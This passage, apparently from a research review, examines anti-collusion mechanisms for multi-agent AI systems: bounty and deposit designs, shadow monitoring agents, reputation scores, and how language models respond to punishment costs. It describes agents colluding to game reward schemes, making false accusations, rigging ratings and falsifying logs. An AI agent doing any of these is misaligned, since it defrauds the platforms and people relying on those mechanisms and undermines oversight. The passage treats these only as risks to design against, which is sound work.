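Fining agents for failing to punish is difficult mainly because an agent that didn't see an offense looks the same as one that saw it and ignored it. A fund that fines members for not paying in avoids this problem, since it only has to record payments. But someone still has to find the offenders for the fund, and that enforcer must still be motivated and checked.

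How easily agents can cheat a reward scheme depends on where the reward money comes from. Suppose the platform pays 5 points for each confirmed report and fines the offender 3. Two agents can then arrange for one to offend and the other to report it, and share a profit of 2 points before reporting costs. The design in *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which addresses collusion among robots and other embodied agents, closes this loophole by paying the reporter from the offenders' confiscated deposits, so the two agents would only be moving money between themselves.

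However, that reward equals the combined deposits of everyone the reporter names, so a reporter can earn more by naming more agents. The penalty for a false report should therefore rise with the number named. *Breaking the Secret* requires reporters to put down a deposit of their own. It also considers that the colluders might all abandon their plan after a report, which would make an honest reporter look like a liar. The design relies on collateral that the colluders have posted with one another to make this unprofitable.

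A platform can also reduce the gain from lying by choosing enforcers that have no rivals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty pool for agents that report others, and "shadow agents" that watch without competing for the same resources. For a shadow agent, g is zero, so with k = 1, d = 0.5 and a reward of 2, a false accusation brings no profit even without a penalty. A larger reward would make false accusations profitable again, and an agent whose only purpose is to detect collusion has no other reason to avoid making them.

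Partner choice doesn't require the platform to pay anyone, but it relies on records that agents may help to write. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes reputation scores that combine measures such as completed tasks and punctuality with feedback from other agents, and that give more weight to recent conduct. It also lists ways to corrupt these scores, including colluding on ratings and falsifying logs. If agents choose partners by such a score, false accusations can still be made through ratings instead of reports.

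### Which human findings could apply to designed agents

Findings that follow from costs and information are the most likely to carry over to artificial agents. An agent that maximises its earnings won't enforce a rule at a loss, and rewarding it for every punishment gives it a reason to punish cooperators. The two experiments with learning agents are consistent with this, as they rewarded enforcers only for punishing offenders and the agents learned to do so. In the human experiments, paying observers for any punishment reduced sharing, but not when observers could punish only selfish players.

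Language models don't always respond to costs as the inequalities assume. The cost of punishing had less effect on the four models Liu and colleagues tested than on people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often as the cost rose. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two. All four are now old, so a designer would have to measure how current models respond before relying on a fee to restrain them.

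Human revenge is harder to transfer to artificial agents because it rests partly on anger. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites research in which people punished more after watching an unrelated video that made them angry than after one that made them happy. An agent trained only to earn points doesn't get angry, though it may still learn to retaliate if that deters others from reporting it.

Language models are a less clear case, since they learn from human writing. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to rate their emotions before deciding made them punish more, and the effect was larger than in people for three of the four models. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how severely an agent enforces a rule, even when the costs and the offence stay the same, though this doesn't show that the models felt anything.

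People's leniency towards victims who don't punish may depend on the belief that victims are entitled to forgive. This doesn't obviously apply to an agent that handles purchases for a company, because the company bears the loss and decides whether to overlook it. The platform can state whether victims have to report. Nobody appears to have tested whether language-model agents would judge a silent victim more leniently than a silent bystander.

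Other human findings depend on what people infer about motives. When observers received a bonus for punishing, players may have shared less because they feared being punished even after sharing, or because the bonus made punishment seem less like disapproval. The first explanation could apply to any agent that loses something when it is punished after complying. The second requires an agent that considers why others punish, which the simple learning agents could not do. Language models might react this way, but this is also untested.

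In the signalling explanation, people trust punishers because punishing is more often worthwhile for trustworthy people, which makes it evidence of good character. This inference may fail for artificial agents, because an operator can instruct an untrustworthy agent to punish offenders just as easily as a trustworthy one. In the fishing game, agents trained on harmful advice broke the norms more often than good agents did, yet most of their reports were accurate. A partner who chose agents for their accurate reports could easily have ended up with one that overfished.
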